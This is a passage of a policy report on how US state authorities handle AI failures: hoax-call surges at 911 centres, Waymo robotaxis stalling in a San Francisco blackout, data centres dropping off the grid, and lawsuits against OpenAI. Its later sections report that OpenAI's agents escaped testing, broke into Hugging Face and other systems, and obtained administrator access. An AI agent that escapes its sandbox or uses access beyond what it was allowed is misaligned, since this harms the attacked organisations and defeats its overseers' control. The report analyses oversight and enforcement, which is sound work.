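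Seventy extra calls in an hour is plausible. In October 2016, police in Surprise, Arizona, received more than 100 hang-up calls within minutes after a teenager's software made people's phones dial 911. Well-meant automation can cause problems too. The New York Times reported in 2023 that 911 centres near ski resorts were getting dozens of false calls a week from phones and watches that had mistaken skiers' falls for car crashes.

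### Staff, networks and neighbours

Many centres already have empty posts like those in the table. The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch and the National Association of State 911 Administrators surveyed 774 centres and reported in 2023 that, on average, about one job in four had been vacant between 2019 and 2022. New call-takers need months of training, so a centre cannot meet a sudden surge by hiring. It can call in off-duty staff, and two extra people would make a large difference.

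The centre could also send some calls to a neighbour. If it shared its queue with another centre of the same size that was having a normal evening, 20 call-takers would handle 310 calls an hour and the average wait would fall to about 8 seconds. If hoaxers were also making 70 calls an hour to the neighbour, the average wait would be about 136 seconds. Rerouting therefore works well against an attack on one county but much less well against one on a whole region.

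A centre's ability to cope also depends on its equipment. Older 911 networks can usually divert calls only to a backup centre chosen in advance, and the caller's location may not go with them. Internet-based systems, known as Next Generation 911, can spread calls over many centres and pass on location, texts and pictures. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered phone companies to deliver calls in the new format when state or local 911 authorities ask for it. But the authorities must first pay for their own side of the system, and a 2018 federal study estimated the national cost at $9.5 billion to $12.7 billion.

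Some states have almost finished the change and others are far behind. Cal OES, which also runs California's 911 programme, spent more than $450 million on a new network but moved only about two dozen of the state's roughly 450 centres onto it. After those centres had problems with calls, it decided in 2025 to change the design. Newer networks can also fail. During an outage in Australia in 2025, emergency calls did not get through.

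### Should AI screen the calls?

AI already answers some calls for these centres, mostly on non-emergency lines. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that Snohomish County, Washington, and Chattanooga, Tennessee, were using a voice assistant from the start-up Aurelian. The assistant takes reports of problems such as noise and parking, and transfers anyone who seems to have an emergency. This is a sensible use because the same staff often answer both kinds of line, so taking fewer routine complaints leaves them more time for 911 calls.

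Using AI to reject suspected hoaxes on the 911 line itself would be much riskier. During the surge, a hypothetical screening tool that catches 90% of hoaxes and wrongly flags only 2% of real callers would catch 63 of the 70 hoaxes each hour and flag two or three real callers. But a centre that receives 120 real calls an hour receives 2,880 a day, so on every ordinary day the tool would flag about 58 people who needed help and probably no hoaxers.

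A synthetic voice isn't good evidence of a hoax either. Some people who cannot speak use devices that talk for them, and an iPhone that detects a severe crash plays a recorded message to 911 if its owner does not respond. A screening tool might also be less accurate for callers who whisper, panic or have an accent that was rare in its training data.

During a surge, a centre could use the tool's output to set the order in which staff answer calls, then switch the tool off when the surge ends. No caller should have to pass an automated check before reaching a person. Even a lower place in the queue could be fatal for somebody in cardiac arrest, so the centre would need to test the tool on recordings of real emergencies first and check every flagged call afterwards.

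### Who investigates when the caller is in another state?

Local police normally open the case, since they have the recording and the victim. They soon struggle if the caller is elsewhere, as the Wichita police would have with a caller in Los Angeles. The FBI can trace the call across state lines and get records from phone and internet companies. Federal prosecutors can then charge the caller under laws against interstate threats and hoaxes. Since 2023 the FBI has run a database where police departments share reports of swatting, which helps investigators see when calls to 30 towns came from one person. Fusion centres can warn police in places the caller has not reached yet.

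The FCC deals with phone companies and illegal calling more than with individual emergencies. It can trace illegal calls through the companies that carried them, order those companies to block the traffic, and fine people who disguise their number to cause harm. Federal law already restricts automated calls to 911 lines. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the same law, so a hoaxer cannot argue that a cloned voice is exempt. But fines come months or years later, and many hoaxers are teenagers or live abroad.

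State 911 offices distribute the money from fees on phone bills, and many also set training standards or manage the statewide network. They do not investigate crimes, but in a surge, an office that manages the network could help reroute calls and tell every centre in the state what the hoaxes sound like. It could do this on the first evening, before the FBI had identified anyone responsible.

None of these bodies is well suited to a case like Philadelphia's, where an AI agent makes a false report that no person intended. The federal hoax law requires intent, so prosecutors would struggle to charge anybody. The quickest remedy would be for the developer to stop the agent, so a 911 supervisor would need to know whom to call late on a Saturday night. New York and Illinois should give their 911 centres the emergency contacts that large developers file with them.

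## What can state utility commissions do when AI fails in power, water or transport?

A state utility commission can order the companies it regulates to stop using a faulty AI system. It can also investigate them, fine them and refuse to let them charge customers for the damage. It can seldom give orders to the company that built the AI. Robotaxis are an exception, because Waymo both develops its driving software and holds the permits to carry passengers. When Waymo's cars stalled across San Francisco in December 2025, California's commission obtained figures from the company that the city could not get, but other bodies wrote the new rules.

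### What a commission controls

Every state has a commission that regulates privately owned utilities, mainly because customers cannot switch to a competitor. The commission approves prices and usually sets safety rules for electricity, gas and water companies. Some commissions also license transport firms. Utilities run by cities and cooperatives generally get little supervision from the commission.

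That exception matters for water because local governments own most of the large systems. If the town owned the plant in the earlier chlorine example, the state's drinking water regulator would normally handle the problem instead. The regulator could order the town to warn residents or change how it treats the water. The federal Environmental Protection Agency can also issue emergency orders if state and local authorities have not acted to protect people.

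A state utility commission's quickest tool is a safety order. Fines can be very large but tend to come late. After a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) took until 2015 to impose a $1.6 billion penalty. A commission can also make a utility's shareholders, rather than its customers, pay for the utility's mistakes. In 2017 the CPUC refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric recover $379 million of wildfire costs from customers. A utility that connected a poorly tested AI agent to its switches would run the same risk, which should make its managers more careful about what they buy.

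A commission's powers over a utility don't extend directly to the utility's AI supplier. The commission could demand the model's activity logs from the utility, but the utility might not have them. Unless its contract gave it a right to the logs, the utility would have to rely on the supplier to share them voluntarily.

State commissions share oversight of electricity with federal regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and wholesale power sales, while states regulate the local lines that deliver power to customers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and FERC approves them. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005, after the 2003 blackout. They apply in Texas too, although FERC does not regulate wholesale prices on most of the state's grid. The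 state commission would investigate if an AI system cut off power to a neighbourhood, while FERC and NERC would investigate if it tripped lines between states.

### The night the robotaxis stopped

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send requests to remote workers to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). At about 5 p.m. the requests began arriving faster than the workers could answer them, and cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

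The best figures come from Waymo's (2026) answers to the CPUC. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such retrievals.

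SFCTA also describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo added that some stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic. The company does not appear to have published how many cars got stuck, and its representatives would not tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo that a car was keeping a fire engine from a fire on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Lurie had to text because the official route, Waymo's hotline for first responders, had failed.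 The city's emergency department called it 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March.

Waymo's remote assistance is in effect a call centre, and it failed in much the same way as the overloaded 911 centre in the previous section. The company told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Its national fleet was then more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each assistant even with every assistant on duty. That many assistants can handle a few requests at a time, but a blackout produces hundreds at once.

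### What each regulator did

In California, a robotaxi company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to use the roads and another from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Cities have no say in either. San Francisco's transport and planning agencies challenged Waymo's passenger permit in 2023, partly because the commission had not limited the number of cars or required reports of blocked streets.

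On January 6, 2026, after the blackout, a CPUC judge asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. Waymo first claimed that the numbers were confidential, and the judge reprimanded it. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed them and described the disclosure as voluntary. It also told the commission that the outage raised no safety issue for the current rulemaking to address.

The commission seems to have largely accepted this. In August it approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The next month a commissioner proposed new robotaxi rules. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) covered permits, exemptions and airports but had no section on power cuts. Waymo does not appear to have been fined over the blackout.

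The DMV went further on April 28, 2026, when it adopted rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can also declare a zone off limits, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The blackout was only one reason for the rules, since a 2024 law had already called for the emergency zones. The rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, speed or area instead of suspending its whole permit.

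The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, after three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV called this an "imminent hazard to public safety," Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped using freeways in every other state as well, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, so one state's order changed how the cars operated nationwide within days.

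The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, regulates vehicle design and can order recalls. When the blackout began, it was already investigating Waymo over cars that had passed stopped school buses. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up times, as Austin's school district had requested after 19 incidents. Waymo recalled the software that December. NHTSA does not appear to have opened a separate investigation into the blackout, which may be because the cars worked as designed but there were too few people to answer them.

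Legislators also responded with SB 1246, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. Starting in July 2028, the law will require companies to let emergency officials move or shut down a car remotely and to send a technician on request. A company can be fined up to $10,000 for each car that blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after such a request, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*.

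The 30-second rule would have helped a lot in December 2025 if Waymo had hired enough people to meet it. The two-minute rule would have helped less, because a car waiting for a remote worker may be unable to leave. Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These fixes should work in another blackout, but they might not work in an earthquake that also brought down the mobile network. The cars would then have no remote help, as a legal scholar pointed out in a commentary for Stanford CIS, a law school centre on technology. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. The CPUC could make such proof a condition of its passenger permits.

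### When data centres leave the grid

AI can also strain the grid without malfunctioning, because the data centres that run it use so much power. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to their own backup power at once. The grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors. Grid operators had not expected the loss, according to NERC's *Incident Review*.

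A grid has to match supply to demand from second to second, so suddenly losing customers can destabilize it. When demand drops, power stations briefly produce more than customers are using. The surplus makes their turbines spin faster, which pushes the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, generators and other equipment disconnect to avoid damage, which can cause a blackout.

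In 2024 the frequency rose only slightly, though operators had to bring the voltage down. The line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds as it automatically tried to reconnect. The data centres' equipment counts dips and switches to backup power after several in quick succession, a design that Bauer (2025) called "3 strikes you're out" in a NERC presentation. Data Center Dynamics reported that staff at many sites then had to switch back by hand, and that the demand did not return for hours.

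According to Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, another line fault in the same area moved about 3,800 megawatts to backup power on July 22, 2026. The event was two and a half times the size of the first and the largest of its kind that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. Emanuel Bernabeu, a PJM manager, said the data centres were "disconnecting too early". PJM cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, well inside the 30 that NERC allows, but the next event may be harder to manage.

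NERC's standards have traditionally applied to grid companies and power stations rather than their customers. In March 2025 Bauer listed as unresolved whether large users should have to register with NERC, which would let it set rules for them directly. That September NERC sent grid companies an alert with recommendations on connecting and studying large users. The companies had to respond but did not have to follow the recommendations. The 2026 event suggests that advice alone had not been enough to get the equipment in Virginia fixed.

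State commissions may have an easier route, because they approve the terms on which utilities serve large customers. Virginia's commission created a separate class for very large users in November 2025, with long contracts and minimum payments. It could presumably also require data centres to stay connected through a brief voltage dip.

Anyone who tries to stop a dangerous AI model by cutting power to its data centres without telling the grid operator could cause the same surge as in the Virginia events.

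### Texas's power to disconnect large users

Texas has given its grid operator, ERCOT, the clearest authority over data centres. Under SB 6, enacted on June 20, 2025, ERCOT can have large users disconnected when it is already imposing blackouts to keep the grid from collapsing. Energy Central's *Texas law gives grid operator power to disconnect data centers during crisis* puts the threshold for large users at 75 megawatts. The disconnection rule covers only users that connect after December 31, 2025, and exempts critical industrial and natural gas sites, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. ERCOT must also set up a voluntary scheme that pays large users to cut demand at 24 hours' notice.

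Future data centres are a bigger worry in Texas than existing ones. By October 2025, users had applied to connect 205 gigawatts of demand to the grid, up from 56 gigawatts a year earlier, and data centres made up 70% of the total (Brown, Gerbas and Irvin, 2025). The state's record demand in 2023 was about 85 gigawatts. Many of the proposed projects will probably never be built, but even a fraction of them would make it much harder to share out power in a winter storm.

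The state's utility commission has to turn the law into detailed rules. It published a draft on connecting large users in March 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. It has also set conditions on individual projects. In one order, it let a data centre share a site with a wind farm on condition that the data centre disconnect fully when ERCOT tells it to in a transmission emergency, according to the law firm White & Case. ERCOT must give an hour's notice "when practicable".

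SB 6 deals with a shortage of power, which is the opposite of Virginia's problem. It lets officials disconnect a data centre because of conditions on the grid, regardless of what its computers are doing, so ERCOT could not use it to stop a model attacking hospitals while Texas had plenty of electricity. A governor might have to rely on emergency powers for that.

### AI in the control room

Utilities have so far used AI mostly to advise their staff. Machine learning helps them forecast demand and solar output, spot wildfires on camera and decide which equipment to replace. In 2025 California's grid operator began testing a generative AI tool that reads reports of equipment outages, and PG&E uses another to search documents at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Some local networks do reroute power around a broken line automatically, but that software generally follows fixed rules. NERC requires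 certified human operators in the control rooms of the high-voltage grid.

Software that only informs or advises operators can still cause a blackout. The alarm software that failed in Ohio before the 2003 blackout controlled no switches, and an AI assistant that summarised 200 alarms but left out the important one could do similar damage.

Commissions tend to review AI software when a utility asks to charge customers for it and has to show that it is worth the money. California also requires electric utilities to explain the models they use to estimate wildfire risk. A commission could similarly ask whether any AI tool in a control room can act without an operator's approval, and when staff last ran the system without the tool. The second question is probably more revealing, because people lose skills they don't practise.

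### If one product failed in several states

Suppose utilities in California, Texas and Virginia use the same AI product to manage switches on their local lines. After a routine update, it starts cutting power to neighbourhoods in all three states.

| Who | What they could order | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Each utility's control room | Staff to disconnect the product and work the switches by hand | Anything at another utility |
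| Grid operators | Power stations to produce less as demand falls, then more as it returns | A repair to the product |
| Each state's commission | The utilities it regulates to stop using the product | City-owned utilities, other states' utilities and usually the supplier |
| FERC and NERC | Compliance with standards for the high-voltage grid | Changes to local distribution |
| The US energy secretary | Emergency measures for generation and transmission | Changes to local switches |

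The utilities and grid operators, which have practised for blackouts, would lead for the first few hours. Nobody in the table is responsible for the product. The supplier could fix the product everywhere at once, but it would be acting under its contracts. Each utility might also think at first that the fault was its own.

The Energy Department is best placed to connect the cases because it is the federal lead for the energy sector and utilities already have to report serious disturbances to it, some within an hour. NERC also runs an information-sharing centre that could warn other utilities that use the product. But neither could simply order a software company to withdraw an update.

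California's action against Waymo suggests that one determined state can sometimes get a product changed nationally. It worked because Waymo needed the state's permit. A utility's software supplier doesn't need a permit from the utility commission, so the commission would have to secure its powers through the utility's contract with the supplier before anything went wrong. It could refuse to approve spending on an AI control product unless the supplier agreed to keep logs, answer the commission's questions in an emergency and withdraw a faulty update on request. Commissions could use their existing national association to agree on the wording of these terms and to keep a list of which utilities use which product, so that the first state to notice a fault would know whom to call.

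## How quickly can a state attorney general stop a harmful AI product?

A state attorney general can demand within days that a company stop using a dangerous AI system, but only a judge can order it to stop. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 attorneys general sent OpenAI a demand 13 days after the company disclosed its role. California sued 118 days after the disclosure. As of December 5, no judge appears to have ordered OpenAI to change anything.

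The attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, and in most states voters elect one. Unlike the utility commissions and the California DMV, an attorney general can act against a company that is not a utility and holds no permit. That makes the office useful for AI, since most AI products need no permit.

### From a warning to a court order

An attorney general's quickest tool is a public warning, which can be issued on the day of an incident without proving anything. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) describes one from December 2025, in which a bipartisan group told OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to put better safeguards on their chatbots. A warning can make customers more careful, but it doesn't take the product off the market.

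A cease-and-desist letter is a demand that a company stop doing something, usually with an implied threat of a lawsuit. On August 3, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking him to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until the company showed it could run them safely. They did not have to prove a violation first, and wrote only that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law. Because they had not proved one, OpenAI could lawfully have ignored the request. Their demand that it preserve its records had more force, because a court can punish a company for losing evidence.

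A subpoena compels a company to hand over information. Alabama, which had signed the letter, subpoenaed OpenAI on August 20 under the state's deceptive trade practices law. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the purpose as discovering whether OpenAI had broken that law, so officials can issue a subpoena well before they have a case. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) gave the company 25 days to answer 16 requests. The state wanted the names of everyone involved in the tests, records of any employee's safety concerns and documents on every other break-in by an OpenAI model. Cal OES has no comparable power under SB 53.

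A state attorney general needs a court order to force a company to stop. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency order that preserves the existing situation until the judge can hear both sides. A preliminary injunction can last until the trial, and a permanent one follows if the state wins. In their August letter, the 15 attorneys general wrote of an "imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm", language a state might use to argue for an urgent order. None of them appears to have asked a court for one over the Hugging Face incident.

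A settlement needs the company's agreement, so its timing depends on how badly each side wants a deal. California's talks with OpenAI about the company's restructuring, which did not concern an incident, took about a year and a half.

| Action over the Hugging Face incident | Date in 2026 | Days after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers | Days after OpenAI disclosed its role |
|---|---|---|---|
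| Letter from 15 attorneys general | August 3 | 23 | 13 |
| Alabama's subpoena | August 20 | 40 | 30 |
| California's subpoena | September 30 | 81 | 71 |
| California's lawsuit | November 16 | 128 | 118 |

The state was not responsible for the first ten days of delay, because OpenAI did not announce its role until July 21. It is harder to explain why California, where OpenAI is based, sent its subpoena almost six weeks after Alabama.

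### Why laws written before AI still apply

Consumer protection laws cover how a business behaves, whatever it sells. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. If a company promises to watch its models closely and does not, the state can call the promise deceptive without defining artificial intelligence. Alabama and Florida are relying on similar statutes, and Florida's attorney general can also bring claims under the common law, the rules judges have developed through earlier cases.

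Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. California argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments.

The deception claim looks safer than the nuisance claim because OpenAI published its promises, and a court can compare them with what it did. The nuisance claim is more ambitious because the July agents broke into particular companies' systems, and the state must connect those break-ins to a danger to the public. But if a judge accepts the nuisance claim, the state could seek changes to how OpenAI tests its models even if all the company's public statements were accurate.

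In November 2025, 36 attorneys general told Congress that states "must be empowered to utilize existing laws" against AI risks, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026. He served a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued 47 days later in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

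In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs weeks before the attack that agents were getting out. He also lists other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information and OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents obtained administrator-level access. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a further allegation that the company did not do the continuous monitoring it had promised in its safety framework.

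California alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. It is unclear how many affected anyone outside OpenAI, because Bonta says the company refused to give him details of them all. Even so, the investigation produced a figure that was new to the public, four months after an incident that Cal OES concluded OpenAI did not have to report.

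Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so. The lawsuit should give the state another way to get the documents, since each side can demand evidence from the other. This could add months.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants it to repay money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the practices and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once against both defendants, the total would be:

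80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI could easily pay that. If the court instead counted each misled Californian customer, 100,000 customers would bring the total to $500 million. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but Bonta based his claims on the two older laws. He may still be able to use SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another statute is presumably an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

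The court order matters more than the money because it could change how OpenAI runs its tests. It would need careful wording, since an order to test "safely" would be hard to enforce, and one that required a particular kind of sandbox might be out of date within a year.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company told CNBC that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

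OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by their models. But by late September Bonta's team was already "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI, he told TheWrap (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*). No other developer has disclosed anything on the scale of 700 agents attacking one company, so starting with OpenAI seems reasonable. The complaint would be stronger if Bonta never acted against anyone else.

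OpenAI paused training on its own before any court could have acted. According to Headwaters Wire, the company announced on September 25 that it had paused training its most capable models, and it resumed on October 1. Bonta's subpoena came on September 30, so it cannot have caused the pause.

### What the 2025 restructuring agreement adds

California has power over OpenAI that it lacks over most AI companies because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the state's attorney general oversees how charities use their assets. When OpenAI wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), it needed California and Delaware not to object. California Attorney General Bonta's office negotiated a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed that October. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization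 Plan* (2025), Bonta said OpenAI's concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized" and that the company would stay in California.

The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions across the California and Delaware agreements. It considers the most important to be a rule about safety and security decisions, in which the new corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

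The agreement could matter in the Hugging Face case because Bonta accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, which is close to what the agreement forbids the company's directors to do. He did not base the November suit on the agreement, but he could use it to ask how the board decided to continue the tests. If minutes or messages showed directors weighing a delay against the share price, he might have a separate claim against the board.

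Critics doubt that the agreement constrains the company much. In 2025, several told CalMatters that the for-profit business could end up in charge despite the nonprofit's formal control. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, found that only two of the foundation's 11 directors were not also on the company's board. The second, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Directors who sit on both boards may struggle to set aside stockholders' interests, and it would be even harder for a state to prove that they had failed to do so.

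The agreement also covers only OpenAI. If the next serious incident involves a company that was never a charity, the attorney general will have to rely on the ordinary tools.

### Florida and the eight states

The other suits against OpenAI concern ChatGPT, a product on sale, rather than models in testing. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing warnings from staff. Uthmeier wants money and changes to the product, particularly parental controls. OpenAI replied that it was already improving safety with new parental controls and software that predicts a user's age, according to News Times (2026).

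On October 14, eight more states sued. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, Boone reports. OpenAI said it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

Neither Florida's suit nor the October suits appear to have produced a court-ordered change to ChatGPT so far. OpenAI has added safeguards under pressure, but it is hard to credit a particular state, because families have also sued the company and their cases may have moved it first. In September 2025 Bonta said he was "encouraged" by steps OpenAI had taken after one such suit, over a teenager's suicide, and by a recent conversation with Altman (Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). He had not sued over the issue himself. Talking to a company that is already worried about its reputation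 may get results sooner than suing it.

### Are attorneys general the quickest state enforcers?

State attorneys general are probably the quickest to start acting against a harmful AI product, at least when the product needs no permit. They can use existing laws and can investigate before they know whether anybody broke one. But a regulator that issues permits can stop a product much faster. California's DMV took Waymo's cars off the state's freeways without first winning a lawsuit, and the company had to obey.

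Attorneys general can be criticized for acting only after the harm. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so even a letter sent on the day OpenAI disclosed it would have come too late. Attorneys general can answer that they are trying to prevent future harm, which is why the August letter asked OpenAI to stop its hacking tests and why Bonta wants an order covering future conduct. Their tools are better suited to stopping a chatbot that harms users over many months than an agent that does its damage within days.

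Companies may also face inconsistent demands. Fifteen states asked OpenAI to stop its most dangerous hacking tests, while federal agencies, under Executive Order 14409, are designing a process to measure models' hacking skills. A developer that stopped testing entirely would know less about what its models could do. The states offered to accept tests that OpenAI could show were under control, but they did not specify what proof would satisfy them, and California or Alabama might want different proof.

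States can reduce duplicate requests by working together. On June 12, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with one subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026), so the company could answer one set of questions instead of 42. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported that the subpoena concerned the safety of ChatGPT's users. States did not coordinate as well over Hugging Face. Alabama took several of its requests almost word for word from the joint letter, which should have saved OpenAI some work, but California ran its own investigation. The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball).

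Political motives are hard to rule out among elected officials. All 15 signers of the August letter were Republicans, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*. When Alabama announced its investigation, it called the data breach "massive", although Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. But Bonta, a Democrat, later sued over the same incident, and neither party could have supplied 42 attorneys general by itself. The political incentive probably affects the wording and timing of these actions more than the choice of target, and a judge will still want evidence.

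The shortage of technical staff may be the most serious weakness. The 15 attorneys general took their facts from news reports, OpenAI's announcement and Hugging Face's technical account. Alabama then asked for "all documents" about the tests, which could produce far more material than a consumer protection office could understand. Lawyers can establish that a company broke a promise without understanding its models in detail. But to ask for an emergency order, they would need to explain to a judge within days which system is dangerous, what switching it off would do and whether a narrower fix would work.

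States could share that expertise, as they already share subpoenas, by jointly paying for a small group of engineers available to any attorney general. The group could help draft the first letter and identify which logs to request. It would be most useful in the first week, when a company's engineers are often the only people who know what happened.

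## Can a governor order an AI system shut down?

California's governor could probably order a company to shut down an AI system that was putting many people in serious danger, and would not need a judge's permission first. No governor appears to have tried this, and legislators had fires and earthquakes in mind when they wrote the law that would allow it. In November 2026 a state report proposed a separate shutdown power for AI, but the legislature has not voted on it.

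### What the governor can do now

Under the California Emergency Services Act of 1970, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency when a disaster or "extreme peril" threatens people and property in the state. The danger must be, or be likely to become, too great for any single city or county to handle. The governor also needs a request from a local government or a finding that local authorities cannot cope.

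The act lists examples of emergencies, including fire, flood, epidemic and "cyberterrorism". An AI agent that disabled hospitals while trying to finish a task might not count as a terrorist, but the governor would not have to decide that, because the list also includes "other conditions". The governor could also act before anyone was hurt, because an area need only be "likely to be affected".

This is still a high threshold. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met it, because the company contained the attack and nobody was in physical danger. An agent shutting down hospital networks in several counties almost certainly would meet it.

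During an emergency, the governor can use all of the state's police power in the affected area and issue written orders that have the force of law. The governor can also suspend state regulations that would slow the response, and commandeer private property or staff if the state pays their reasonable value. An order to switch off a model would rest on the police power. Commandeering might be more useful for making the company's engineers available to the state, though engineers who objected might not cooperate fully.

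The act's penalties are weak for this purpose. Anyone who willfully disobeys an emergency order commits a misdemeanor, with a maximum fine of $1,000 and up to six months in jail. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, although the threat of jail might deter its executives. If the company refused to comply, the governor would probably have to go to court, where a judge could impose much larger penalties for contempt.

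A state of emergency in California has no fixed end date. The governor must end it as soon as conditions allow, and the legislature can end it by a resolution of both houses. Governor Newsom's COVID-19 emergency lasted almost three years.

Governors' powers differ in other states. New York's list of disasters includes a "cyber event", but its governor can mainly suspend laws, for 30 days at a time. In March 2020 legislators also let the governor issue directives, but they withdrew that power a year later. In Texas the governor's emergency orders have the force of law, but a disaster declaration lapses after 30 days unless the governor renews it. Washington State's governor may prohibit any activity if there is reason to believe that doing so would help protect life, health, property or the public peace. That wording would fit an AI shutdown well. Microsoft and Amazon, which run many of the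 servers that AI companies use, are also based in the state.

### What courts allowed in the pandemic

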